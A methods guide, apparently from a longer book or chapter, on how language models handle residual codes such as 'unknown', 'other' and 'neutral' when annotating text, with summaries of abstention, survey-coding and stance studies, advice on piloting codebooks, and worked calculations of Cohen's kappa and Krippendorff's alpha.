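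Asking the model to quote its evidence makes invented labels easier to spot. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model must leave a value empty unless the paper being annotated states or necessarily implies it. For each value it fills in, the model must quote the supporting passage, and software searches the paper for the quotation. Xue and colleagues point out that finding the quotation proves only that the words are in the paper, not that they support the value.

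Page references are even weaker evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it against the original papers. The model accepted three of four passages of random text as correctly extracted, and gave page numbers for two of them. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the quotations against the labels. In the text about Sheryl Crow, the only passages a model could quote are about walks and a vegetable garden, and neither supports the label "entertainment".

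## When the text gives an answer and the model picks "unknown"

A model can also make the opposite mistake and pick the residual option when the text gives an answer. Suppose a report on the pension march mentions near the end that families sang all the way to the ministry. This describes how the marchers behaved, so the correct label is *no violence*, not *conduct not described*. Adding a residual option to prevent invented answers may cause more of these errors.

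### An extra option on logic puzzles

The most detailed experiment on this error used logic puzzles instead of documents. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of facts and a statement, and asked whether the statement was true or false. The current version tests three low-cost commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The main test used 500 computer-generated puzzles from FLD, which take up to 20 steps to solve, and 500 human-written puzzles from FOLIO, which have shorter chains of reasoning. Each of the 1,000 statements was either true or false.

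When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5 percent of the puzzles. The rate was 39 to 69 percent on FLD and 15 to 22 percent on FOLIO. On four sets of four-option exam questions, adding the same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4 percent of any set.

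The contrast might come from the wording around the options. For the puzzles, the researchers also rewrote the task sentence to ask whether the statement was true, false or undetermined, while for the exam questions they only lengthened the list of options. It may also matter that "unknown" is a normal answer to a logic puzzle, which a model can rule out only by finding a proof, whereas exam questions nearly always have the right answer on the list. Lettered options don't explain the contrast, because the puzzle results barely changed when the answers became A, B and C.

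Another test replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose it almost as often as "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstention, whatever it is called. But the task sentence still mentioned undetermined statements, so the models could work out what the word was for. One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The test shows that renaming a residual code won't stop models from overusing it if the rest of the prompt reveals its function.

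The models chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct. On 600 further puzzles whose facts left the statement undecided, they chose it 85.1 percent of the time. The share of "unknown" labels that are correct depends on how common such items are. If 100 of 1,000 items have no answer, these rates would give about 85 correct "unknown" labels and 310 wrong ones, so 22 percent would be right. If 500 have no answer, 71 percent would be right.

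### Reasoning, training and size

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Ling and colleagues could check whether the reasoning had changed too. They used a separate classifier to infer the conclusion of each written trace. The classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4 percent of the traces without the extra option and 37.0 percent with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy. They infer that models often reach the correct answer and then override it at the last step.

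The traces for the abandoned puzzles support this only weakly. The classifier found the correct answer in 40.6 percent of them and the opposite answer in 37.4 percent, which the researchers concede is no better than an even split. One of their printed examples counts against it. Its premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so the statement that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing required Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this trace as having reached "false", but failing to prove a statement does not refute it. The model never derived that Jack is human, so its final answer matched its incomplete reasoning.

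Their other printed example is more worrying for annotation. The same model combined five facts into a complete proof without the extra option, but with it, the model looked for a fact that stated the missing step directly, found none and stopped. A model reading a long article could stop early in the same way if it has an acceptable label for not finding the answer.

Abstention rose with the number of steps a puzzle needed, although it could exceed 20 percent even on puzzles of one to three steps. It also depended on *instruction tuning*, the stage in which developers train a model on example answers so that it follows instructions. In the two smallest models of Google's Gemma 4 family, this stage raised accuracy on FLD, but each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of unwarranted abstention. The two largest models showed almost no such increase. This is partly because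 the larger models already abstained more before tuning, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of size.

Ling and colleagues also examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 of them. Adding the "unknown" option made that answer much more likely in the last eight layers, most of all in the instruction-tuned version. This shows where the change appears, but they did not test whether the earlier layers held the correct answer.

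### How many abandoned answers did the models know?

To test whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked again. The models got about 66 percent of the puzzles they had abstained on right. Guessing would give 50 percent, so they knew some of the answers. If they knew a share *k* and guessed the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, and *k* is 0.32. On this estimate, the models could only guess at about two thirds of the puzzles they had abstained on.

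Even 32 percent may be too high. In the follow-up message, the model was asked to pay more attention and told that the puzzle "can be reasoned out", so the models had a second attempt and a strong hint. Ling and colleagues call the figure a strict lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with that wording.

The original runs give a lower estimate of *k*. The models lost 19.8 points of accuracy by abandoning 34.5 percent of the puzzles. If their results on the other puzzles stayed about the same overall, they had originally answered 57 percent of the abandoned ones correctly (19.8/34.5), which puts *k* at about 15 percent.

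The next table makes a similar comparison for each model. A model that can correctly answer a share *s* of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest will score *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If it stops guessing, it will score *s*, which is twice the original accuracy minus 100 percent.

| Puzzles and model | Accuracy with two options (%) | Accuracy with "Unknown" added (%) | Expected accuracy without guessing (%) |
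|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek | 78.4 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| FLD, GPT | 61.9 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| FLD, Gemini | 76.5 | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| FOLIO, GPT | 84.2 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| FOLIO, Gemini | 88.0 | 79.2 | 76.0 |

The last two columns never differ by more than four points. The accuracy figures look much like those of models that stopped guessing once they could answer "unknown", although the models still gave some wrong answers where a model that never guessed would have abstained. Ling and colleagues describe the abstentions as a bias and not an inability, but judging by their numbers, the abstentions are probably a mixture of the two, with more inability than bias.

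A researcher still can't treat those abstentions as harmless. In a codebook, "not stated" is a claim about the text, so it is false if the text states the answer but the model missed it. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained, the models didn't separate missing information from their own failure to find the answer. They gave the puzzle, not their own ability, as the reason in at least 94.6 percent of cases. Recording the annotator's doubt in a separate field, as Hamdi and colleagues did, is therefore worthwhile because the residual code then describes only the text.

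### From puzzles to texts

The 34.5 percent rate should not be used as an estimate for text annotation, because few codebook decisions need a chain of ten deductions and many projects use larger models. Ling and colleagues also report that the copies of the models they ran on a partner company's hardware performed very differently from the public versions.

The problem is much smaller in Wang and Song's short biographical texts, which are closer to ordinary annotation. The models almost never missed an occupation, age or country that a text stated, although Luna sometimes abstained when only pronouns revealed a person's gender. Models seem more likely to abstain wrongly when the evidence is indirect, as it is in the report about singing families.

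In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models rarely abstained on answerable questions but often answered unanswerable ones, nearly the reverse of Ling and colleagues' result. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which they made by deleting everything before the final question in a math or science problem. The models replied in free text, and a judge model decided whether each reply counted as abstaining.

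Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions that lacked the extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and found that the reasoning models abstained correctly 24 percent less often on average. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased correct abstentions without adding many unwarranted ones.

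These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but the difference in set-up is still informative. Ling and colleagues put "Unknown" on a short list and mentioned it in the task sentence, while the models in *AbstentionBench* usually had to point out the problem without being prompted. A model can therefore abstain too much in one format and too little in another, so a general reputation for caution or overconfidence is a poor guide to how it will use a particular codebook.

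### Non-answers in open-ended surveys

Surveys often let people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. Many of these answers have no usable content. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, had three models sort 5,072 German answers about why people took part in a survey panel. The 22 categories included *no reason* and *other*. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, used newer models to code 1,419 young Americans' answers about dating supporters of the other party, with four codes for answers that took no stance.

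| Study | Code | What it covers | How models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| von der Heyde and colleagues | *No reason* | "Don't know", an explicit lack of reasons, fillers such as "???" | F1 of 0.3 or less without fine-tuning; GPT-4o gave over 60 percent of these answers no valid code |
| von der Heyde and colleagues | *Other* | Meaningful reasons outside the list | F1 of 0.3 or less without fine-tuning; models used it too rarely |
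| Hudde and Taflinger | *Don't know* (2.9 percent of answers) | Explicit uncertainty | The best three models did not do substantially worse than both student assistants |
| Hudde and Taflinger | *Unclear* (10.4 percent) | Unclear meaning, a misread question, another language, remarks about people in general | Same |
| Hudde and Taflinger | *No answer* (3.9 percent) | A refusal such as "N/A" | Same |
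| Hudde and Taflinger | *Nonsense* (3.0 percent) | Random letters or unrelated text | Same |

In the German study, the models had an F1 of around 0.9 on common reasons such as the payment, interest and fun. Two human coders agreed well on the scheme as a whole, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. The models had difficulty with *no reason*, partly because they treated "???" or "xxx" as if the respondent had left the field empty. They returned no valid category for these answers, so the software recorded the labels as missing, and answers that belonged in *no reason* looked like a process failure.

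The prompt probably also made *other* harder to use. Von der Heyde and colleagues told the models to assign exactly one category and to make a best guess in difficult cases. When an answer gives an unusual reason, the best guess is likely to be the nearest substantive category. Adding descriptions or examples did not reliably help with these two codes and sometimes made the results worse. Fine-tuning on 4,048 human-coded answers raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.71, its best without fine-tuning, to 0.87, mostly because the model handled the non-substantive codes better. The fine-tuned model left only four answers in the test set without a valid code.

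Hudde and Taflinger's results are much better overall. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a kappa of 0.72 against the researchers' own coding, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the two student assistants. Their per-code comparison is a weak test, though, because a model can match the students on a code that the students handled badly. The two studies also differ in models, language, topic and codebook, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the four separate codes helped. The design is still worth copying because each code has a recognizable condition and an example, and the models output their own uncertainty as a separate number.

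### "Neutral" and "none" in stance coding

Stance coding records whether a text supports or opposes something, and the remaining texts usually go under "neutral" or "none". On some data, most of the errors strong models make now involve this residual category. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 2,584 Chinese conversations. The model made 655 errors, and in 620 of them either the correct label or the model's label was "neutral". In the other 35, it confused support with opposition. For Claude Sonnet 5, 609 of 710 errors involved "neutral".

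Part of the problem may be Li and colleagues' definition of "neutral", which covers texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, texts that only report information, and texts too ambiguous to classify. A model's "neutral" can therefore mean either that a reply is clearly off topic or that the model couldn't determine which side it takes. "Neutral" is not always the hardest category, though. On separate English texts, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 82 percent for "neutral", higher than for either side, compared with 59 percent on the conversations. In a conversation, the side taken by a reply like "exactly" depends on the message before it.

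Findings differ on whether models overuse or underuse residual categories. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) found that GPT-4o mini slightly overused "undefined" when labeling Reddit comments about the war between Israel and Hamas.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Models sorted statements on eight controversial topics into arguments for, arguments against, and statements that make no argument. Their most frequent error was to label a neutral statement as an argument, and GPT-5.2 was among the models with the strongest tendency to do so. The study suggests that asking a model to find arguments encourages it to see them. Expectations about the topic may also contribute. On the death penalty, 43 percent of the errors by the three best models were neutral statements labeled "against", whereas on marijuana the most common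 error was to label them "for". These errors resemble the labels that Luna supplied from memory, except that they involve a familiar debate rather than a famous person.

On the same data, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made the other error, often labeling factual arguments neutral. One of these was a sentence reporting that students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores. Human annotators had coded it as an argument against uniforms. The study's predecessor, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), found that GPT-4 also leaned toward "neutral".

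Some of these errors may come from faulty reference labels. In the 2026 study, an annotator reviewed 442 statements on abortion where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference, and judged 205 of them borderline. The annotator changed the reference label for 90 of these, and 83 of the changes matched the model's label. Even so, the annotator upheld 80 percent of the 442 as model errors, so vague cases explain only part of the problem.

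Overall scores can hide this problem. Oded points out that a classifier can raise its average F1 by sending ambiguous comments to the residual class, so he also reports an F1 for the two sides alone. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had models code whether statements about migrants express solidarity, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. The strongest models agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another, but their systematic errors could still bias the estimated trends.

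### Why a model leans one way or the other

Whether a model chooses a residual code depends on how much support it finds for a substantive label and how much support it interprets the codebook as requiring. Some features of a prompt mainly change this requirement. An instruction to make a best guess or look for arguments lowers the requirement, which makes the model more likely to underuse the residual code. Drawing attention to "undetermined" in the task sentence raises the requirement. Because changing the requirement trades one error for the other, a single change in wording can reduce invented answers and increase unwarranted abstentions.

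A model is more likely to overuse "unknown" when finding the answer requires a long inference, recognizing sarcasm, or knowing an earlier message, because the answer is easier to miss. When the model has strong expectations about a topic, it tends to underuse "unknown" because it finds support that the text doesn't contain. A broad definition of the residual category can cause overuse whatever the text, as with the *descriptive* code in Tai and Li's audit.

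The evidence for most of these causes is indirect. Ling and colleagues varied the option experimentally, but on puzzles. The survey and stance studies mostly compared models and prompts that differed in several ways at once. The effect of model size was also inconsistent, since it helped in Ling and colleagues' tests but made almost no difference in *AbstentionBench*.

When a model overuses the residual code, adding labeled examples to the prompt is more promising than telling it to count weak evidence. That instruction lowers the requirement for every item and may bring back invented answers. In Hudde and Taflinger's study, adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt helped most on the codes where the models had done worst. For the protest study, the examples could include a few reports like the one about the singing families, where a single remark settles the label.

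## Testing the codebook and the model on a pilot sample

Published studies disagree about whether models overuse or underuse residual codes, so a researcher can't tell from them what one model will do with one codebook. A pilot on a few hundred items answers that question before the model labels the full collection. It has six steps:

1. Code a small random sample by hand.
2. Have several models label the same sample, along with some test items that the researcher knows to be uncodable.
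3. Read the items on which people or models disagree, and those that several models put under "other".
4. Revise the codebook and repeat on fresh items, until new wording no longer settles the disagreements.
5. Measure the final version on items that played no part in the revisions.
6. Decide which items in the full collection people will read.

### The first sample

The first sample should be random, because a hand-picked one can't show how common each kind of uncodable item is. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, tested GPT-4 on newspaper articles about protests. They recommend at least 100 to 200 random cases for developing the prompt and another 100 to 200 for reporting its accuracy. Two people should code the first set independently, before they see any model's labels.

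A sample of this size can miss rare problems. If 2 percent of reports need a category that the codebook lacks, 100 random reports will include none of them about 13 percent of the time, so the second step adds test items. Besides the silent items described earlier, the protest study could include several reports like the ones on the football club, the man who set himself on fire and the police line, plus a few articles cut off after three sentences. Ten of each kind are enough to show whether a model never uses the right code. The researcher should score them separately from the random sample, because combining the two would make uncodable items look far more common than they are.

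The second step needs more than one model with one prompt. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report demonstrations in which small choices, such as the model or the wording of the prompt, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend varying the prompt and the model, and repeating runs.

### What disagreements show

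Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people and models on material from 14 published political science studies. From each study they took 100 random texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled the texts using the same codebooks. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labeled 20 texts.

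Agreement among the three people ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02, about chance level, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table divides the studies at an alpha of 0.4 into two groups of seven.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement of each model with the people, leaving out the oldest model (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
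| Disagreement between models on texts where people agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between models on texts that divided people | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows give the average *Gini impurity*, which for a yes-or-no question is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, an average of 0.075 means that two models picked at random differ on about 8 percent of texts, and 0.250 means that they differ on about 27 percent. Disagreement between models is therefore a sign that a text is hard, but an incomplete one, because two models still agree about 73 percent of the time on texts that divided people.

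When the three people split two to one, the models agreed with the majority about two thirds of the time, as would someone who copied one of the three at random. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Arabic comments that annotators had labeled as sexist or not. On the contested comments, one annotator in three disagrees with the majority label by definition, and the models disagreed with it 30 to 45 percent of the time. Much of what counts as model error on such items may be agreement with the minority view.

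Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues took two of the studies and asked five specialists to label the ten texts from each on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60 percent of the time on the low-agreement texts. With only two possible labels, random labeling would produce about 50 percent agreement.

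The researchers tried to identify hard texts before labeling them, using six features such as rare words, negation and hedging, but had little success. Only length was clearly associated with disagreement, and only among human annotators. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends on how a passage relates to a particular rule, which is a good reason to run the pilot with the actual codebook.

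### Are models and people equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent", meaning that models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and that both have trouble with the same texts. They conclude that when a model's label differs from the human label, researchers should not automatically assume the model is wrong. That is sound advice, especially for ties, but the equivalence is weaker than the term suggests.

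The human standard was low, since few researchers would want to publish labels from people whose alpha is 0.28, even if a model matches them. The three people had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The difference can be large, as it was for the credit-claiming codebook in Tai and Li's audit.

The researchers also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles, with GPT-5.5's help. When they repeated the comparison with three detailed codebooks from other researchers, the stronger models still did well. On BFRS, the twelve-category codebook on violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three people.

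One hundred texts per study is a small sample for a rare category. In four of the studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were "yes", so changing a single label could shift alpha considerably. Because the 14 questions allowed only "yes" or "no", we can't tell from the main results whether models and people use a residual code in the same way.

A model can also agree with human annotators as often as they agree with each other, yet make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two people disagree on 10 of 100 protest reports for no consistent reason, and a model disagrees with each of them on 10. If the model's disagreements are all on reports like the one on the pension march, which it labels *no violence* instead of *conduct not described*, its errors push the study's result in one direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026)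 calls this systematic error, as opposed to random error, which has no consistent direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends detecting it by checking a model's errors within each category on a reference sample instead of relying on average accuracy.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) shows that a judge model can match human coders on average agreement and still miss distinctions that people agree on. The judge and human experts coded how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. When coding what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the judge agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.52 versus 0.54). Yet when both people had chosen the same one of the four possible outcomes, the judge chose it only 44.9 percent of the time. Merging the outcomes into "kept the claim" and "dropped the claim" raised this to 85.2 percent,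 so the judge usually recognized the broad outcome but often missed the finer one. The 44.9 percent figure is imprecise because the items came from a set of 100, but it is low enough to suggest a problem with the judge as well as the codebook.

Models with similar overall scores can also make different kinds of errors. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, two families of models had similar macro F1 scores, 0.799 and 0.771, but made opposite errors.

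*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small test for ordered scales that separates errors caused by the task from errors caused by the model. Two new people label a sample using the same instructions as the model, and the researcher scores their labels against the reference used to score the model. If the people are wrong on a share *h* of items and the model on a share *m*, the method attributes *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's errors to the task. With *h* at 10 percent and *m* at 20 percent, that is a third of the model's errors. The method applies this formula separately to near misses, where the label is one step off, and to larger errors.

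The formula is more a convention than a measurement. If the new annotators and the model are wrong on exactly the same 20 percent of items, it attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself. In a pilot, it is more useful to compare which items each got wrong. The items that the new annotators get right and the model gets wrong are the best evidence of a fault in the model.

### When several models choose "other"

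A model may often choose "other" because it tends to overuse that label or because a codebook entry is vague. If several models independently choose "other" for the same items and describe similar content, the codebook probably lacks a category.

Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, had three models from different providers code engineering students' survey answers about their use of AI. The researchers ran two pilots, with 5 and then 25 answers per question, and treated repeated use of "other" by several models as evidence of a gap in the codebook. They then added codes for students who had AI generate a complete answer in one go, for those who tried a problem themselves before asking for help, and for emotional benefits such as less frustration. They froze the codebook before coding all the answers.

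Frequent use of "other" was informative because the code had a narrow meaning. Answers such as "N/A" went into a separate "uncodable" category, and answers from students who didn't use AI went into another. The models flagged uncertainty separately and had to add a note whenever they chose a residual code. If one code had covered all of these cases, frequent use might only have meant that many students left the question blank.

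In the protest study, suppose three models label the same six pilot reports "other". If the notes describe people burning, starving or cutting themselves, the codebook needs a category for self-harm. If they describe unrelated events, such as a bomb hoax, a lost permit and a boycott, "other" is the right label. The researcher still has to read the reports, because models can misread a report in the same way. If an existing category fits, its rule needs revising, and a new category would only add another boundary between categories.

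A low number of "other" labels may not mean that the list of categories is complete. In the student survey, the final codebook told models to prefer a partial fit over "other" for one question, which could hide any remaining gaps. Geng and colleagues also had no human-coded sample. All three models gave identical codes without a flag for 445 of 756 answers (58.9 percent), and a fourth model decided the rest. They stress that this agreement shows that the codes are reliable, not that they are valid.

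### Revising the codebook

One of the 14 studies in the replication asked whether texts by US foreign policy advisers during the Cold War concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Alpha among the three human annotators was about 0.27. The codebook defined "yes" as a focus on the opponent's politics and "no" as a focus on military matters, and had no third category. One of the disputed texts discussed diplomatic steps over Angola, including a warning to President Mobutu of Zaire, who received US aid, not to divert American equipment. Neither definition clearly fits a warning to an aid recipient, so the annotators may have disagreed because a category was missing, not because the text was a close call between the two.

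One of the researchers wrote a longer codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human annotators rose to 0.64, and alpha between them and several models was between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

Some of the human gain may come from familiarity, since the same three people labeled the same texts again and one of them had helped write the new rules. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test, since ten used the old codebook and twelve used the new one on the same 20 texts. Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Agreement with the three researchers was only slightly higher with the new codebook, at 66 percent compared with 60, and that difference could be chance. The new codebook made the labels more consistent,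 but there is weaker evidence that it also brought them closer to the intended concept.

Experts may not have time to read every disagreement, so *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of using a few hours of expert time. The project labels what math tutors do in sessions, using 29 kinds of move and a "none" class. Two education experts had revised its codebook over six months. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models from six providers apply it to 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. They then revised the codebook using the utterances the models disagreed on most, and tested each revision on 4,032 other utterances with expert labels.

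| Method of revision | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (earliest version) | – | 53.4% |
| A model revises alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's proposals | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on the version |
| Experts answer a model's questions about the disagreements | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label disputed utterances and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
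| Experts revise over six months | About 300 hours, including all their other work on the project | 57.8% |

Disagreement between models about an utterance doesn't show which label the experts would choose, so a model's proposed changes to the codebook are guesses. Having the experts edit those guesses barely helped. In the most successful method, each expert labeled 60 utterances without seeing the models' labels and gave a reason for each choice. The utterances were chosen to cover as many competing labels as possible. A model then used the experts' answers to rewrite 24 codebook entries. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

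The comparison with six months of work makes the method look better than it is, because the experts spent their three hours after those six months, when they already knew the material. They also did the labeling task last. The study covers only one project with two experts. No group labeled randomly chosen utterances, so the study shows more clearly that labels with reasons help than that selecting disputed items does.

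For the protest study, I would copy the form of the expert's task. If someone reads the police-line report, chooses a label and writes "pushing counts as force only if someone is hurt", they have supplied a rule that can go in the codebook.

### Deciding which items go to people

People can read only part of a large collection, so the researcher needs a signal for finding the items most likely to be mislabeled. Four such signals are common.

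**Disagreement between models** is most useful when the models are competent and make different mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may only reflect its own weakness. Using several providers may also help. A study by He and colleagues found much more variation between models from different providers than between models from the same one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, found that judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. These findings can both be true, because the first concerns variation in labels on tutoring transcripts and the second concerns shared errors in choosing between two answers. A mixed panel is a sensible precaution, but agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten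 independent annotators.

**Repeated runs** need only one model. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times on each text, with random variation allowed. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts people disagreed about and 11 percent of those they agreed on. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were only 2 percent and 1 percent, so its stable labels were almost no help in judging whether a text was difficult.

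A model can also give a wrong answer consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 runs on graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its runs on 77 percent of the question sets, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The model is old and the questions are harder than most annotation tasks, so the error rate won't carry over, but models will also give some consistent wrong answers when they annotate text.

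**Stated confidence** takes little extra compute, since the model just adds a number to its label. In Ding's comparison on 50 questions, repeated runs had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had 0.21, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was better. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, sorted labels from least to most confident and measured how early the errors appeared, on a scale where random order would score 50. GPT-4o's stated confidence scored between 59 and 66 on three tasks, while two open-weight models stayed close to 50.

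The gap between the probabilities of a model's top two labels worked better, at 64 on average. Adding up these gaps across the models that chose the same label reached 67. In one task, checking the 20 percent of labels with the lowest summed gaps found about half of all the errors. These models are obsolete, and some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but the scoring method is easy to reuse on pilot data.

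**An explicit residual label** is the only one of the four that can record what is wrong with an item. It is most useful when its codes are specific enough to show what a reader can do about each item. Someone has to rule on a tie between categories, but would read the report on the pension march only to check that the model hadn't missed something.

| Signal | Extra cost | What it finds | When every model assumes that the pension march was peaceful |
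|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | One run per added model | Unclear rules, ties, one model's own mistakes | All models answer *no violence* |
| Repeated runs | Several runs of one model | Items near a boundary for that model | The answer stays the same |
| Stated confidence | One more field | Some hard items, depending on the model | Confidence may be high |
| Residual label | One or more codes | Items that a model recognizes as uncodable | No model uses the code |

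All four share the weakness shown in the last column. In Wang and Song's experiment, comparing the models would have exposed the occupations that only Luna supplied from memory, but not the gender labels that all three inferred from the same first name.

Different models can often make the same errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems and gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in that study was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Both studies tested knowledge, and a good codebook should leave less room for shared misconceptions. Using better models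 may not remove the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

To find errors that no signal flags, researchers can have people read some of the unflagged items. Suppose the models disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 protest reports and agree on the other 8,500. A person reads a random 200 of the 8,500 and finds 8 wrong labels. That is 4 percent, which implies about 340 errors in the 8,500, with a plausible range of roughly 170 to 650. If most of the 8 are reports that don't say whether violence occurred but were labeled *no violence*, the researcher should revise the rule for such reports and rerun the models before sending anything else to people.

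Two people should label each flagged report independently, with the option to mark both labels as defensible. Specialists agreed on only 60 percent of the texts that most divided the models, so a single expert's label would often reflect how that expert decides close cases. If the two labelers still disagree after discussion, they should record the report as unresolved so that the later analysis can account for the uncertainty.

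## Measuring reliability when some items are uncodable

Most studies that use a codebook report a single figure for how well their annotators agreed. If the annotators gave some items a residual code, that figure depends heavily on how the researcher handled those items before calculating it.

Suppose two annotators read 100 protest reports and record whether the protesters used violence. They can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot code", which here means that the report doesn't describe the protesters' conduct. The table shows how their answers combine.

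| | B: yes | B: no | B: cannot code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| **A: no** | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| **A: cannot code** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Two annotators label 100 reports "yes", "no" or "cannot code", and they agree on 70. Of the other 30, they split 10 between "yes" and "no", 10 between "yes" and "cannot code", and 10 between "no" and "cannot code". A researcher can correctly calculate a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, 0.53, 0.58 or 0.71 from these labels, depending on how "cannot code" is treated.

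### The formulas for kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get pₑ, the researcher multiplies the two annotators' shares for each category and adds the products. In the example, that is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.36. The annotators actually agree on 0.70, so kappa is 0.34/0.64, or 0.53.

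Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories with no order, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × M / E.

Here n is the number of labels, M is the number of mismatched pairs, and E is the sum of the products of the label totals for every two different categories. The example has 200 labels (80 "yes", 80 "no" and 40 "cannot code") and 30 mismatched pairs. E is therefore 80 × 80 + 80 × 40 + 80 × 40, or 12,800, and alpha is 1 − 199 × 30/12,800, which is also 0.53.

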